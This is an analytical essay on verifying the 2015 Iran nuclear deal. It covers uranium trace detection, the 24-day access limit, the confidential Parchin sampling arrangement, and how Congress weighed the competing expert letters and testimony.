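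These findings are better evidence for Moniz's view than Kalaye was. Inspectors found uranium at two sites after years of disuse and seven months in which Iran refused them access, and the work at Varamin had been fairly small in scale. The evidence is still imperfect because nobody outside Iran knows how hard it tried to clean either site. It also doesn't count against much of the critics' case, which concerned work without uranium.

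Inspectors also can't learn from traces where the rest of the material went. According to USIP, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board in June 2021 that the agency did not know the current location of the uranium that had been at the three sites.

A positive test result may prove little, as happened at Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected past weapons work. An Iranian official said that Iranian experts took samples there in 2015 without inspectors present (The Jordan Times, *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*). Laboratories found two particles of man-made uranium, despite what the IAEA called a years-long effort to clean the site. According to Solomon (2016), this was too little for the agency to be certain that nuclear material had been there. But the agency did conclude that the test results and satellite images failed to support Iran's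 explanation that it had stored chemicals for conventional weapons.

The Israel Project's fact sheet was more persuasive on this point than on Kalaye. It argued that a government would hesitate to end the deal over proof of "some" nuclear activity if nobody could say what the activity was. In the test cases, the IAEA often needed satellite images, documents or Iran's own answers to interpret the particles.

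### What the Energy Department tested

In July 2015 Moniz told Politico about experiments that went beyond these historical cases (*Moniz*, 2015). To test how hard it would be to detect traces left by work with nuclear material, Energy Department specialists used "very limited quantities of uranium" and tried to clean it up, without success. Moniz concluded that three weeks would be far too short for Iran to be sure it had hidden the evidence.

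The public account seems to give little more detail than that. To judge the result, another scientist would need to know how much uranium the specialists used and whether it was a gas, a powder or a metal. The scientist would also need to know how long the specialists spent cleaning, how many trials they ran and how often the laboratories found uranium afterwards. Finding it in 50 trials out of 50 would be strong evidence, but finding it in two out of two would not.

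It is also unclear whether the specialists only cleaned surfaces or replaced them as well. Heinonen expected the Iranians to lay new floors, retile the walls and take out the ventilation, and remarked that renovating a home doesn't take three weeks. An experiment in which people only scrubbed a contaminated room could show that scrubbing fails, but it would not address his concern about renovation.

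At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives on 28 July, Moniz told members that he could give them further evidence "in a classified environment". They could ask to see it, although most would have needed help to assess it. Independent scientists without a security clearance could not check the experiments. They could study the IAEA's published methods and the history of Kalaye, and both made his claim plausible.

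He was fairly careful to limit his claim to work with nuclear material, and he told the House that stopping a covert programme would always depend on American and allied intelligence as well. Kerry was less careful at the same hearing, and said Iran could not hide the remnants of such work in 24 days or even in "2,400 years". Uranium does last that long, since half of any uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to decay. But Iran wouldn't need the uranium to decay if it could remove the contaminated parts of the building.

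An Energy Department official who spoke anonymously to The New York Times conceded that Iran might at first be able to hide work on the high explosives that set off a bomb, but said this would be harder once it started using uranium in the tests. Conversion, metal production and centrifuge testing all left contamination, the official said, and removing it was like trying to get all the grease off a car that had done 100,000 miles.

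### Could a small workshop disappear?

Heinonen agreed that Iran could not erase a large facility in three weeks. He was concerned about smaller sites, such as a workshop making uranium parts for a weapon. According to the Israel Project's fact sheet, he told reporters that this work would fit in a building of 239 square yards (about 200 square metres) and that Iran could remove the equipment "in one or two nights".

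Kelley, in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, an analysis on SIPRI's website, argued that people who thought this were "completely wrong". Robert Kelley's case rested on what happens at each stage of the work:

- Technicians turn uranium hexafluoride into a powder called green salt, mix it with magnesium chips and heat it in a steel vessel. Liquid uranium sinks to the bottom, leaving a contaminated vessel and waste that contains traces of uranium.
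- They melt the metal in a vacuum furnace and cast it. This contaminates crucibles, moulds and pump oil, and thin films of uranium burn and flake off inside the furnace.
- They machine the casting to its final shape on a lathe. A fifth of the metal or more may come off as chips, many of which burn in air.
- They dissolve the scrap in acid to recover the uranium, because highly enriched uranium is too valuable to throw away.
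- They wash themselves and their clothes. The water carries particles into drains and septic tanks, where inspectors can take samples.

A state would also have to practise. Kelley expected dozens of trials with natural or depleted uranium, possibly starting years before any work with enriched uranium. He pointed to Al Atheer, a building Iraq had designed for this purpose, with separate areas for natural and highly enriched uranium. At about 5,000 square metres, it was 25 times the size of Heinonen's workshop.

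Al Atheer is weaker evidence than it looks. Inspectors recognised its purpose in 1991, but Iraq had not yet handled any nuclear material there, so the case doesn't show whether Iraq could have cleaned up the site. Its size shows what Iraq wanted for a weapons programme, but a government rushing to make one bomb might use a smaller site.

Kelley also accepted that a state could do the work in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the sides, but said the contaminated boxes would be difficult to clean, remove and dispose of. A crew might, however, load them onto lorries without cleaning them. Kelley showed that making metal parts produces a great deal of contaminated waste. His dispute with Heinonen depends on how much of it would escape into a carefully designed building, and he gave no figure for that.

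Albright took a position between the two. He told senators that he and his institute were neutral on whether Congress should support the deal. He thought Iran could probably hide a small centrifuge factory and some explosive tests. It could probably also hide a small enrichment plant with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges, he thought, if it had designed the plant for quick removal and kept the uranium contained. He thought it would struggle to hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges, large-scale conversion, or explosive work that used natural uranium.

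Other specialists made a similar distinction. In *Parsing the Iran Deal*, Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015) thought it "extremely unlikely" in most cases that Iran could hide work with nuclear material in 24 days, but possible that it could remove evidence of other work, such as tests of detonation systems. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator with Iran, told The New York Times that more significant activity would probably leave traces that were harder to remove, though he still wished the limit had been shorter.

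The table summarises these judgements. Readers can assess the entry on computer modelling without an expert's help, because modelling uses no uranium and a person can carry the files out in a pocket.

| Activity | Does it leave nuclear traces? | Could Iran have removed the evidence in three weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment with thousands of centrifuges | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Enrichment with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges | Yes, unless Iran contained it very well | Disputed: Albright thought it likely, while the Energy Department official thought the traces very hard to remove |
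| Machining uranium metal | Yes, in chips, dust and waste | Disputed: Kelley thought not, while Heinonen thought Iran could clear a small workshop |
| Making centrifuges | No, unless Iran also tests them with uranium | Yes, if the factory is small |
| Explosive tests with natural uranium | Yes | Unlikely |
| Explosive tests without nuclear material | No | Probably |
| Computer modelling | No | Yes, within hours |

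Explosive tests without nuclear material can leave other signs, such as chemical residue or a damaged test chamber. But armies test explosives for ordinary reasons, and Iran could say the signs came from such a test.

Experts therefore disagreed less than the public argument suggested. Moniz said that Iran could not hide nuclear work, and critics replied that it could hide a centrifuge factory or a detonator test. They could both be right, but a voter who heard only "they can't hide it" or "they can hide it" would not have known that the speakers meant different activities.

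### One site or the whole route to a bomb

To make a bomb in secret, Iran would have to convert uranium, enrich it, turn it into metal parts and develop the explosives around them. If inspectors caught any one of these activities, the others would be at risk of discovery too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran needs four covert sites and inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting each one, regardless of what happens at the other three. Iran has a 70% chance of hiding any one site, but its chance of hiding all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Inspectors therefore have about a 76% chance of detecting at least one.

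The same numbers support both a critic's claim that Iran could probably hide a workshop and a supporter's claim that it probably could not hide a bomb. In his testimony, Albright likewise listed several activities that Iran could probably hide, but he judged that verification, with some improvements, was likely to be adequate for the first ten to fifteen years. He did not expect it to be adequate after that if Iran expanded its enrichment as planned.

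The 24-day delay affects only part of each site's 30% chance of detection, because someone has to suspect a site before inspectors can take swipe samples there. Suppose the chance of suspicion is 40% and sampling then succeeds 75% of the time, which gives the same 30%. If immediate access made sampling succeed every time, the chance of detecting at least one of the four sites would rise from 76% to 87%. If the delay stayed but better intelligence raised the chance of suspecting each site from 40% to 60%, the chance of detecting at least one would rise from 76% to 91%.

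Other invented numbers could make the delay look more important. But Moniz and Albright both thought a great deal depended on intelligence, the part of the system the public could judge least because the agencies' assessment was classified.

The 76% figure also depends on the four chances being independent, and they might not be. If the same Iranian team designed all the sites, methods that defeated sampling at one would probably defeat it at the others. One well-placed spy might know about all four sites, or there might be no spy at all. An IAEA director general who was reluctant to ask for access to one site would be reluctant to ask for access to the others.

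Suppose Iran is equally likely to be good or bad at hiding things. If it is good, inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting each site, and if it is bad, they have a 50% chance. The average is still 30%, but the chance of detecting at least one of four sites is now 34% if Iran is good at hiding them and 94% if it is bad, or 64% overall. In the extreme case, where inspectors find either all the sites or none, the chance falls to 30%, the same as for a single site.

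Iran might also need fewer sites if it put two activities in one building or relied on weapons research it had already done. With two independent sites instead of four, the chance of detecting at least one falls from 76% to 51%.

Inspectors would also have to detect forbidden work within the breakout time of about a year. They collected the uranium from Varamin and Marivan nearly two decades after the work there had probably stopped.

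## Why was the Parchin inspection arrangement kept secret?

The IAEA promises the states it inspects that it will keep the details confidential, and that promise covered the terms for inspecting Parchin. Iran could have released those terms but didn't. Members of Congress therefore had to judge the JCPOA without reading how the IAEA would investigate a military base where it suspected Iran had done weapons work.

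In August 2015 the press published a draft of the arrangement, under which Iranians would collect the samples themselves. They did so in September with no inspector present. The IAEA said it had controlled the process throughout, and it may well have, but outsiders could not check.

### What the IAEA suspected

Parchin covers about 50 square kilometres south-east of Tehran, and the IAEA was interested in one building there. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) cites satellite images and information from member states which indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder in 2000, put up a building around it and used the building until late 2003. The cylinder matched a foreign expert's published design for a chamber that could contain the blast from 70 kg of high explosive.

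In an implosion bomb, explosives must compress a core of uranium or plutonium very evenly from all sides. Designers can test this on a dummy core while fast instruments record the shock. A test with a tungsten dummy leaves no uranium behind, but designers may also use natural or depleted uranium.

Inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005, before the IAEA knew about the chamber. In February 2012 the agency asked to see the building, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed Iran covering it, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building.

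### The road-map

On 14 July 2015, the day negotiators finished the JCPOA, IAEA director general Yukiya Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a separate plan for settling the agency's questions about past weapons work. The IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) gave Iran until 15 August to explain itself in writing and the IAEA until 15 September to reply with questions. Both would finish all their work by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

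The road-map left the details to two "separate arrangements", one on the outstanding questions in general and one on Parchin. It revealed only that the two sides had agreed on the Parchin arrangement, not what it contained. Opponents of the deal called these arrangements "secret side deals", although the IAEA had announced that they existed and only their contents were secret.

The JCPOA required Iran to implement the road-map, so Iran's obligations under the deal included terms that the public could not read. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Secret Side Deal Reveals Disturbing Flaw in Iran Nuclear Agreement*, Phillips (2015) claimed that governments could lift sanctions only after Iran had resolved the IAEA's concerns. The road-map required Iran only to complete a list of activities "aimed at" resolving them, which it could do on time even if the agency didn't believe its answers.

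### What confidentiality protects

Hibbs and Shea (2015) explained in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself* that the IAEA has safeguards agreements with 180 countries, all of which contain similar clauses protecting information. They argued that without these clauses, governments would not open their nuclear programmes to international inspectors.

Inspectors learn how a plant is laid out, how much it produces and what its machines can do, all of which a commercial rival would like to know. At a military base, the same kind of information could help an enemy choose targets. Iran said that it feared foreign espionage and that the accusations about Parchin came from false American and Israeli intelligence.

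Some states hide things even from inspectors. In 2004 Brazil reportedly kept them from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, but let them see the pipes and gave them full access to the points where uranium entered and left. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons, cited this arrangement as an example of managed access. Inspectors could account for the uranium without learning how Brazil built its centrifuges.

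The United States also has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Hibbs and Shea asked readers to imagine Iran's parliament demanding the IAEA's papers on its negotiations with Washington. Members of Congress would presumably want Amano to refuse that request, as he had refused theirs on 5 August.

This duty bound the IAEA but not Iran, which could share its own information with anyone. According to Hibbs and Shea, Iran had given American negotiators details of the road-map. Kerry nevertheless told Congress that the US government did not have the text of the arrangements and that he had not seen the final wording. He thought his deputy Wendy Sherman might have seen it, but she later said she had not, according to a hostile commentary, the Washington Examiner's *AP Was Right, Critics Were Wrong, About IAEA Side Deal* (2015).

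The case for confidentiality is strongest for facts about the site, such as what is in a building. The case is less obvious for the inspection rules, because Iran would reveal no military secret by disclosing who took samples from the walls. But the IAEA also had a reason to keep the rules private, because if it published a concession to one country, others might demand the same.

### The leaked draft

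On 19 August 2015, George Jahn of the Associated Press (AP) reported from Vienna that he had seen a draft of the Parchin arrangement, under which Iranian technicians would take the samples. That evening AP cut several paragraphs from the story, including the one about who would do the sampling. The Washington Examiner followed the changes. AP restored the details the next day in a second article, then cut them from that one too. An AP spokesman said it was only making room for newer information, as wire services often do, but some supporters of the deal assumed AP was backing away from its claims.

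The Associated Press then published what it said was the whole draft. Its reporters had been allowed to transcribe the document but not to keep a copy. The main terms were these:

- Iran would give the IAEA photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns".
- It would also provide seven samples from inside one building, and others from two points outside the Parchin complex.
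- The work would involve "Iran's authenticated equipment", built to the IAEA's specifications, and the IAEA's own containers and seals.
- The IAEA would "ensure the technical authenticity" of all this.
- Amano would visit afterwards "as a courtesy by Iran".

Two anonymous officials told AP that the draft did not differ from the final version, but there were still reasons for caution. The transcript calls the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic of Iran, a mistake made either in the draft or in copying it. Rofer (2015), in *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong*, also noticed that the document had no sampling plan. Cheryl Rofer had directed environmental clean-up programmes at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and would have expected a detailed plan approved by both sides. She suspected that AP had found a very early draft or an outline.

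IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano said on 20 August 2015 that he was legally obliged to keep the arrangements confidential, as he was for hundreds of others with member states (Amano, 2015, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*). He was responding to an AP report, and said he was "disturbed" by suggestions that the IAEA had handed responsibility for inspections to Iran. He called the arrangements "technically sound" but did not say who would take the samples. US State Department spokesman John Kirby declined to answer when reporters asked whether anything in AP's account was wrong.

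### Would inspectors be in the room?

In an ordinary inspection, IAEA staff wipe surfaces themselves to collect samples. Several specialists thought the agency could safely let Iranians do it. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, wrote on the Arms Control Association's website that this would be unusual but "by no means technically compromising". He assumed that inspectors would be physically present and watching the technicians directly. Hibbs and Shea likewise expected Iranian staff to work "under close observation by IAEA inspectors", who would identify the places to sample.

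Rofer thought the IAEA could manage even without access to the building, and described a procedure. Both sides go to a shop together and buy sealed memory cards for the cameras and a small, distinctive object such as a toy. They load the cards and seal the cameras against tampering. The inspectors wait as near to the building as Iran allows while the Iranians take the samples, keeping the toy in every picture. The cameras may also send live video and GPS positions. Afterwards the inspectors check the seals and review the pictures.

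The sealed cards and the toy would make it hard to use an old film or one staged in advance. Seals on the sample containers would protect the swipes after collection. Rofer concluded that it did not matter who took the samples if the IAEA wrote the plan and could account for every handover.

Olli Heinonen, who had once run the IAEA's inspections in Iran, argued that inspectors had to be present where samples were collected, and called the reported procedure "risky". The Wisconsin Project found little precedent for keeping inspectors out altogether. Between 2003 and 2005, inspectors had taken samples in person at Iranian military sites, including Parchin. Supporters of the arrangement cited South Africa, which in 1993 filmed the destruction of its nuclear test shafts for the IAEA, but inspectors had visited those shafts beforehand and went back afterwards.

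### The September sampling

Iran took the samples in the days before 20 September. A spokesman for its atomic energy organisation told state media that Iranian experts had done the work "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", Agence France-Presse reported. The next day Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, confirmed that Iranians had taken the swipe samples, but said the process had taken place under the agency's "responsibility and monitoring".

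His deputy Tero Varjoranta said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015), that the IAEA had agreed to the sampling points, followed the work by video, still cameras and GPS, and had other experts review the process. He added that the agency had let states do their own sampling more than 40 times. Heinonen answered that he knew of no other case in which the state doing the sampling was under investigation for trying to build nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since the 40 cases might all have been routine, but the published accounts do not name them.

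The table compares this with the usual method.

| Question | Usual practice | Parchin, as the IAEA and Iran described it | What the public did not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wiped the surfaces? | Inspectors | Iranian technicians | Whether inspectors could order extra swipes |
| Where were the inspectors? | In the room | Not with the technicians | Whether they were elsewhere on the base |
| Who chose the points? | Inspectors | Iran and the IAEA agreed on them | Whether Iran had refused any, and how early it knew the final list |
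| How did inspectors watch? | In person | By camera and GPS | Whether the video was live |
| How did they protect the samples? | They sealed the bags on the spot | The IAEA said it had kept an unbroken record of custody | Who closed the seals, and where |

It also remained unclear where the inspectors were. *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) cited Western diplomats who had said IAEA experts at Parchin would observe the sampling. That and the Iranian account could both be true if the experts watched on a screen elsewhere on the base.

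In the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, Heinonen asked whether inspectors had watched the video live or as a recording. Inspectors watching live could notice a crack behind a pipe and tell the technician to wipe it for a sample, but if they saw only a recording, they would have to ask for another visit. He thought Iran might have filmed the building first, then received instructions and filmed the sampling, but nobody outside had confirmed this.

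The choice of sampling points mattered at least as much. A camera can show that a technician wiped the agreed patch of wall, but not whether Iran had tampered with it beforehand. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors found uranium in parts of the building that Iran had forgotten to renovate. Inspectors walking through a room can look for such places, but if the points are agreed in advance, the host knows where to clean. Iran may have had little warning of the exact points, or the IAEA may have chosen them cleverly, but the public was not told whether either was true.

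### Did this disprove "self-inspection"?

According to The Washington Times (2015), White House spokesman Josh Earnest said events at Parchin had proved critics wrong to predict "self-inspections" by Iran. Three Republican congressmen, Mike Pompeo, Peter Roskam and Lee Zeldin, thought the same events appeared to confirm their fears.

The two sides meant different things by "self-inspection". Iranians had collected the evidence without an inspector beside them, so self-inspection in that sense had happened and AP's report was right on its main point. Iran did not decide what the evidence showed, because IAEA experts analysed the samples. Earnest was therefore entitled to say that Iran had not run the investigation, but the inspection did not disprove AP's account of the sampling.

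He also pointed out that Amano had been inside a prominent military site, though critics had said the IAEA would never get into one. Amano and Varjoranta entered the building on 20 September and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. But Iran described the visit as ceremonial, and its envoy to the IAEA had just written that Iran would "not let any inspector go there", according to the Associated Press' *Correction* (2015). A tour by invited guests did little to show that ordinary inspectors could get in when they needed to.

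### Congress asks for the documents

The House majority leader, Kevin McCarthy, complained in August that Congress should not have to learn about a secret agreement from the press. He said the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act entitled Congress to the text. The White House and the State Department said they were satisfied with the arrangements but could not publish them because of confidentiality rules between Iran and the IAEA.

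The House formally complained in Resolution 411, which it passed by 245 votes to 186, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Thursday, September 10, 2015 Daily Floor Review* (2015). In the resolution, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2015) for 10 September, the House found that the president had not complied with the act and that the 60-day review had therefore never begun. On that view, he could not yet waive American sanctions. But the resolution could not bind the president because only one chamber had passed it, and sanctions relief went ahead in January.

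The House had a good case on the wording. The act defined the agreement to include "side agreements" and "any related agreements", and the JCPOA itself required Iran to carry out the road-map. The administration's supporters could answer that the definition starts with an agreement that "includes the United States", and the United States was not a party to the arrangements. They could also say that the president could not hand over papers he did not have. But the act became law nearly two months before the negotiators finished, so they knew what Congress would ask for and could have sought Iran's consent to show Congress the text.

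Ed Royce, the Republican who opened the debate, feared that Iran would treat Parchin as a precedent and keep inspectors out of other military sites. The administration called the arrangement unique to the investigation of Iran's past. It did not change the IAEA's rights under the Additional Protocol or Section Q, and in 2020 inspectors gained access to two other undeclared sites after months of Iranian refusals. But without the text, Royce could not have determined in 2015 whether the arrangement set a precedent.

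He also argued that the United States needed to know how far Iran had got towards a bomb before it could estimate how quickly Iran might build one. The Democrat Adam Schiff replied that members who had reviewed the intelligence knew there was already "an extensive bank of information" about this. Schiff was therefore asking voters who were worried about the secret inspection document to rely on intelligence they also could not read.

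### What the samples showed

On 2 December, Amano reported the IAEA's conclusion that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work continued later. The agency found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

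Iran claimed that the building at Parchin had always been a chemical store, but the laboratories found no explosive compounds or precursor chemicals that would have supported this. They did find two particles of processed uranium, too few to be conclusive, and the IAEA mentioned them only in a footnote. Iran also produced an aerial photograph to contest the satellite evidence, but the agency obtained new images that supported the presence of a large cylinder in the summer of 2000.

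The IAEA therefore rejected Iran's account of the building without establishing what Iran had done there. It said the alterations since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify. Iran had nevertheless completed every activity in the road-map on time. On 15 December the agency's board adopted a resolution on the report and closed its consideration of the matter.

Critics on both sides were dissatisfied. Truthout, an online news site, argued that the IAEA had in effect withdrawn its claim that the cylinder was for weapons tests. That goes too far, because the report still discusses the cylinder under that heading and calls 70 kg of explosive a suitable quantity for such tests. Heinonen thought the agency had stopped too soon. In FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), he wrote that the standard response to an inconclusive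 result was to take more samples. The agency's later reports gave no sign that it had asked for more.

More evidence appeared in 2018, when Israel released papers it had seized from an Iranian archive. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018), in *New Information about the Parchin Site*, matched photographs of a large explosives chamber to satellite images of the building. They also described a record of a test there in February 2003 with a material labelled "U", probably uranium. The IAEA had not yet vetted the archive. If the papers are genuine, Iran's story about chemical storage was false. The papers also show a second building, with a smaller chamber and an X-ray machine for recording explosions, which the IAEA did not visit in 2015. Limiting the inspection to one building may have weakened it more than letting Iranians take the swipe samples.

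### Was the secrecy necessary?

Defenders of the arrangement could say that the alternative was probably no inspection. Iran had kept the IAEA away from the building for more than three years, and diplomats said it would accept an investigation only if Iranians did the sampling. Al Arabiya's *What the secret agreement between Iran and the U.N. says*, which carried AP's explanation of the dispute, also suggested that the choice might have been between this arrangement and no inspection.

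That argument is a better reason for making the concession than for keeping it secret. AP published the draft terms in August, and Iran still took the samples a month later. Amano, his deputy and Iran's spokesman then publicly described much of the procedure. Iran could evidently tolerate people knowing that its technicians had taken the samples.

Amano had good reason, different from Iran's, to withhold the text from Congress unless Iran agreed to its release. Disclosing it without Iran's consent would have broken a promise of a kind he had made to many other governments, and they might then have told his inspectors less. A leak did not have the same effect, because the agency could say it had kept its word. The published explanations don't show why Iran couldn't have agreed to release at least the sampling rules, with the details of the base removed.

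The secrecy made the arrangement hard to judge even for people with the right expertise. Rauf, Hibbs and Shea knew how the IAEA worked, but they defended a procedure in which inspectors stood and watched, which is not what happened. Voters who relied on them in August were therefore relying on opinions about a different inspection. Rofer's account was closer to what happened, but she had inferred it from general practice and could not know which of the precautions she described the IAEA would use.

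The December report gives some indirect reassurance. An agency that only wanted to close the file could have accepted Iran's explanation, but the IAEA rejected it, partly because of samples that Iranians had collected. But the report doesn't show what inspectors would have found if they had been free to choose where to take samples.

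## How did members of Congress decide which experts to believe?

Members of Congress had more help than voters in judging the inspections. They could question witnesses, read classified assessments and ask the energy secretary, a nuclear physicist, for a private briefing. But most could not tell for themselves whether a laboratory would find uranium in a renovated building, and the experts they consulted disagreed.

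When Congress voted in September 2015, about 95% of members followed their party, and all the exceptions were Democrats who opposed the deal. Technical arguments had the best chance of mattering among Senate Democrats, because opponents needed only two more of them to force a final vote.

### Briefings, hearings and a physicist in the cabinet

In *Statement from Senator Warren on the Iran Nuclear Agreement*, Warren (2015) said she had reviewed the text, consulted experts inside and outside government, and received extensive briefings from Obama, Kerry and Moniz. She decided the deal was the best available option. All three briefers she named wanted Congress to let the deal go ahead.

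Opponents of the deal had their own advisers. Nine days into the review period, the Republican senator Tom Cotton spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and told his hosts that they had been a valuable resource on Iran for him and many of his colleagues. Other meetings had little to do with inspections. Representative Ted Lieu met members of the National Iranian American Council, which supported the deal, and later recalled their "heart-wrenching stories" of what sanctions had done to their families.

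Members heard from witnesses who had not negotiated the deal. On 4 August Albright urged senators to look for ways to repair the agreement's weaknesses, and he wanted Congress to pass legislation codifying it. Members could not easily vote for this advice, because the review act let them approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing.

Moniz was the person in the administration best able to answer technical doubts. He had taught physics at MIT and helped negotiate the terms he was explaining. A reader's letter in Talking Points Memo's *More on the 24 Days* gave a thoughtful reason for trusting him: he could recognise the greatest experts on how inspectors detect weapons work, and could follow their arguments. The reader admitted to not understanding the subject and did not claim that Moniz was the greatest expert on it.

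His influence is hard to measure. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iran*, a sceptical commentary, claimed that nobody paid him much attention because his technical knowledge bored most people. He could explain the terms to members, but he was defending his own work, so his opinion was not independent.

Officials sometimes asked the public to trust evidence that only members of Congress could see. Kerry told a journalist that Iran would walk away if Congress forced new talks. "It's not a 'think'—it's a 'know'," he said, and referred the journalist to the intelligence community. The Foreign Policy Research Institute objected that people without a security clearance could not judge this claim. A senator could at least ask to see the intelligence, though it would still be a forecast of what another government would do.

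### The open letters

In August groups of scientists, arms control specialists and retired officers published letters about the deal.

| Group | Signatories | Main claim about verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, for | 29, including six Nobel laureates | The 24-day cap would allow effective inspections of suspected enrichment and of explosive tests with uranium |
| Non-proliferation specialists, for | More than 70 | Inspectors or intelligence services would very probably detect even a secret weapons programme promptly |
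| Retired officers, for | 36 | Technology, intelligence and inspections would reveal cheating |
| Retired officers, against | 190, later 214 | The deal was "unverifiable" |

The Iran Primer's *US Scientists Endorse Deal in Obama Letter* prints the scientists' letter of 8 August in full. Richard Garwin, the first signatory, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Siegfried Hecker had directed Los Alamos. Other signatories were eminent in fields far from inspections. Leon Cooper, for example, had won his Nobel Prize for a theory of superconductivity. Physics Today's *Prominent scientists and engineers praise Iran nuclear agreement* (2015) remarked that the letter compressed detailed technical arguments, which made them difficult for a senator to test.

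The scientists were more careful about physics than about the legal terms. They claimed that inspectors could find tests that used uranium, but made no such claim about tests without it. However, their letter said the IAEA "must be satisfied that it is fully informed" about Iran's past activities, when the road-map only required Iran to complete a list of steps.

The Arms Control Association's *70-Plus Nuclear Nonproliferation Experts Announce Support for Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015) presents a statement signed by specialists with more relevant experience. They included Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, and three other former agency officials, Tariq Rauf, Laura Rockwood and Thomas Shea. Some had worked on the issue for the United States, including the former negotiator Robert Einhorn. The signatories conceded that all of them could find ways to improve the text, but they saw no realistic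 prospect of a better deal.

Daryl Kimball, whose association organised the statement, said it underscored that most experts in the field supported the deal. He may have been right, but the signatures could not establish this, because nobody recorded how many experts had refused to sign or had never been invited.

Adding the letters together would also have counted some people twice. Six of the 29 scientists, including Garwin, signed the specialists' statement as well, and Thomas Pickering signed both that statement and the former ambassadors' letter. *Op-ed by Barry Blechman in The Hill on Iran deal* listed five groups of endorsers, from American scientists to retired Israeli officers. Blechman had himself signed the specialists' statement.

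Counting signatures could do little to settle which retired officers to believe. *The Iran Deal Benefits U.S. National Security*, a letter by Cartwright, Hoar and colleagues, had 36 signatures. The opposing letter had 190 when its organisers sent it to congressional leaders, and The Washington Times (2015) counted 214 two days later, almost six times as many as the supporting letter had. The lists that USIP published give only names, ranks and services, so a reader could not tell which officers had ever worked on nuclear inspections.

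A member of Congress could have found mistakes in the larger group's letter by checking it against the agreement. The letter, published by the Zionist Organization of America as *TEXT OF LETTER FROM 200 RETIRED GENERALS/ADMIRALS*, says the inspections "do not allow access to Iranian military facilities". Section Q of the agreement did not exclude them. The officers also wrote that Iran could continue work on its "heavy-water plutonium reactor" at Arak, without mentioning that Iran had to rebuild it. The smaller group made no comparable error about the text, but it was more confident than most inspection specialists when it promised that inspections and intelligence "will reveal" cheating.

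### Senator Schumer's statement

Chuck Schumer of New York, a member of the Senate's Democratic leadership, announced on 6 August that he would vote against the deal. He considered its nuclear limits in the first ten years, its nuclear limits after that, and its non-nuclear effects. For the first ten years, he thought the United States might be "slightly better off" with the deal. *Senator Charles Schumer* (2015), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, identifies that phrase as the key concession.

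Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist at the Middlebury Institute, replied in Foreign Policy, and Blog for Arizona's *Why Senator Chuck Schumer is wrong on Iran* quotes him at length. The Arms Control Association also replied, in *Why Schumer Is 'Technically' Wrong About the Iran Deal*.

Readers could check some claims against the text of the deal. Schumer wrote, correctly, that inspections were not "anywhere, anytime", and added that "the 24-day delay before we can inspect is troubling". The 24 days were the limit for disputed, undeclared sites, but his wording made them sound like a wait before every inspection. The Arms Control Association answered that inspectors could enter any declared site within 24 hours, and sometimes within two.

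Lewis compared the 24-day claim to opponents' false claim that Obama's health-care law created "death panels." He was right that 24 days was the limit on how long Iran could stall, but he also made mistakes. He suggested that inspectors could request access to a suspicious site with two hours' notice, but the Additional Protocol allows such short notice only at declared sites. He also said Iran had to provide access within two weeks, but that was the time allowed for reaching an arrangement.

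Schumer also claimed that after ten years Iran could be "very close" to a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the caps on enrichment and the uranium stock lasted 15 years. It calculated that breakout time would stay at around 12 months through year 13, because Iran's enrichment capacity would not grow before then. Schumer's date was therefore several years too early. His worry was more reasonable for the period after year 15, for which the association's argument relied on monitoring and other governments' willingness to act. The association described the Additional Protocol as permanent once Iran had ratified it, but Iran had promised only to seek ratification.

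**Claims only experts could check.** Schumer accepted that Iran would find it very hard to hide work with uranium. He argued that even if inspectors found radioactivity, a delay could keep them from learning what Iran had been doing. The association replied that they wouldn't need to know, because any such activity would violate the deal. That is a good legal answer, but governments would still have to decide how severely to respond. Particles later found at Parchin were inconclusive evidence and showed how difficult that decision could be, so Schumer had the stronger argument.

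He also said that Iran might be able to hide explosive tests without nuclear material. Lewis called this objection "specious", yet he agreed that some weapons work was hard to detect "no matter what". He argued that the deal should ban such work anyway, because spies might obtain documents proving a violation, much as prosecutors had caught Al Capone for tax evasion. This is a sound reason to include the ban, but it doesn't answer people who doubt that inspectors could enforce it.

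The critics thought three weeks was too long to wait, yet they demanded access to Parchin 13 years after the suspected work. Lewis saw a tension between these positions, but they are compatible because evidence can deteriorate and still be worth looking for.

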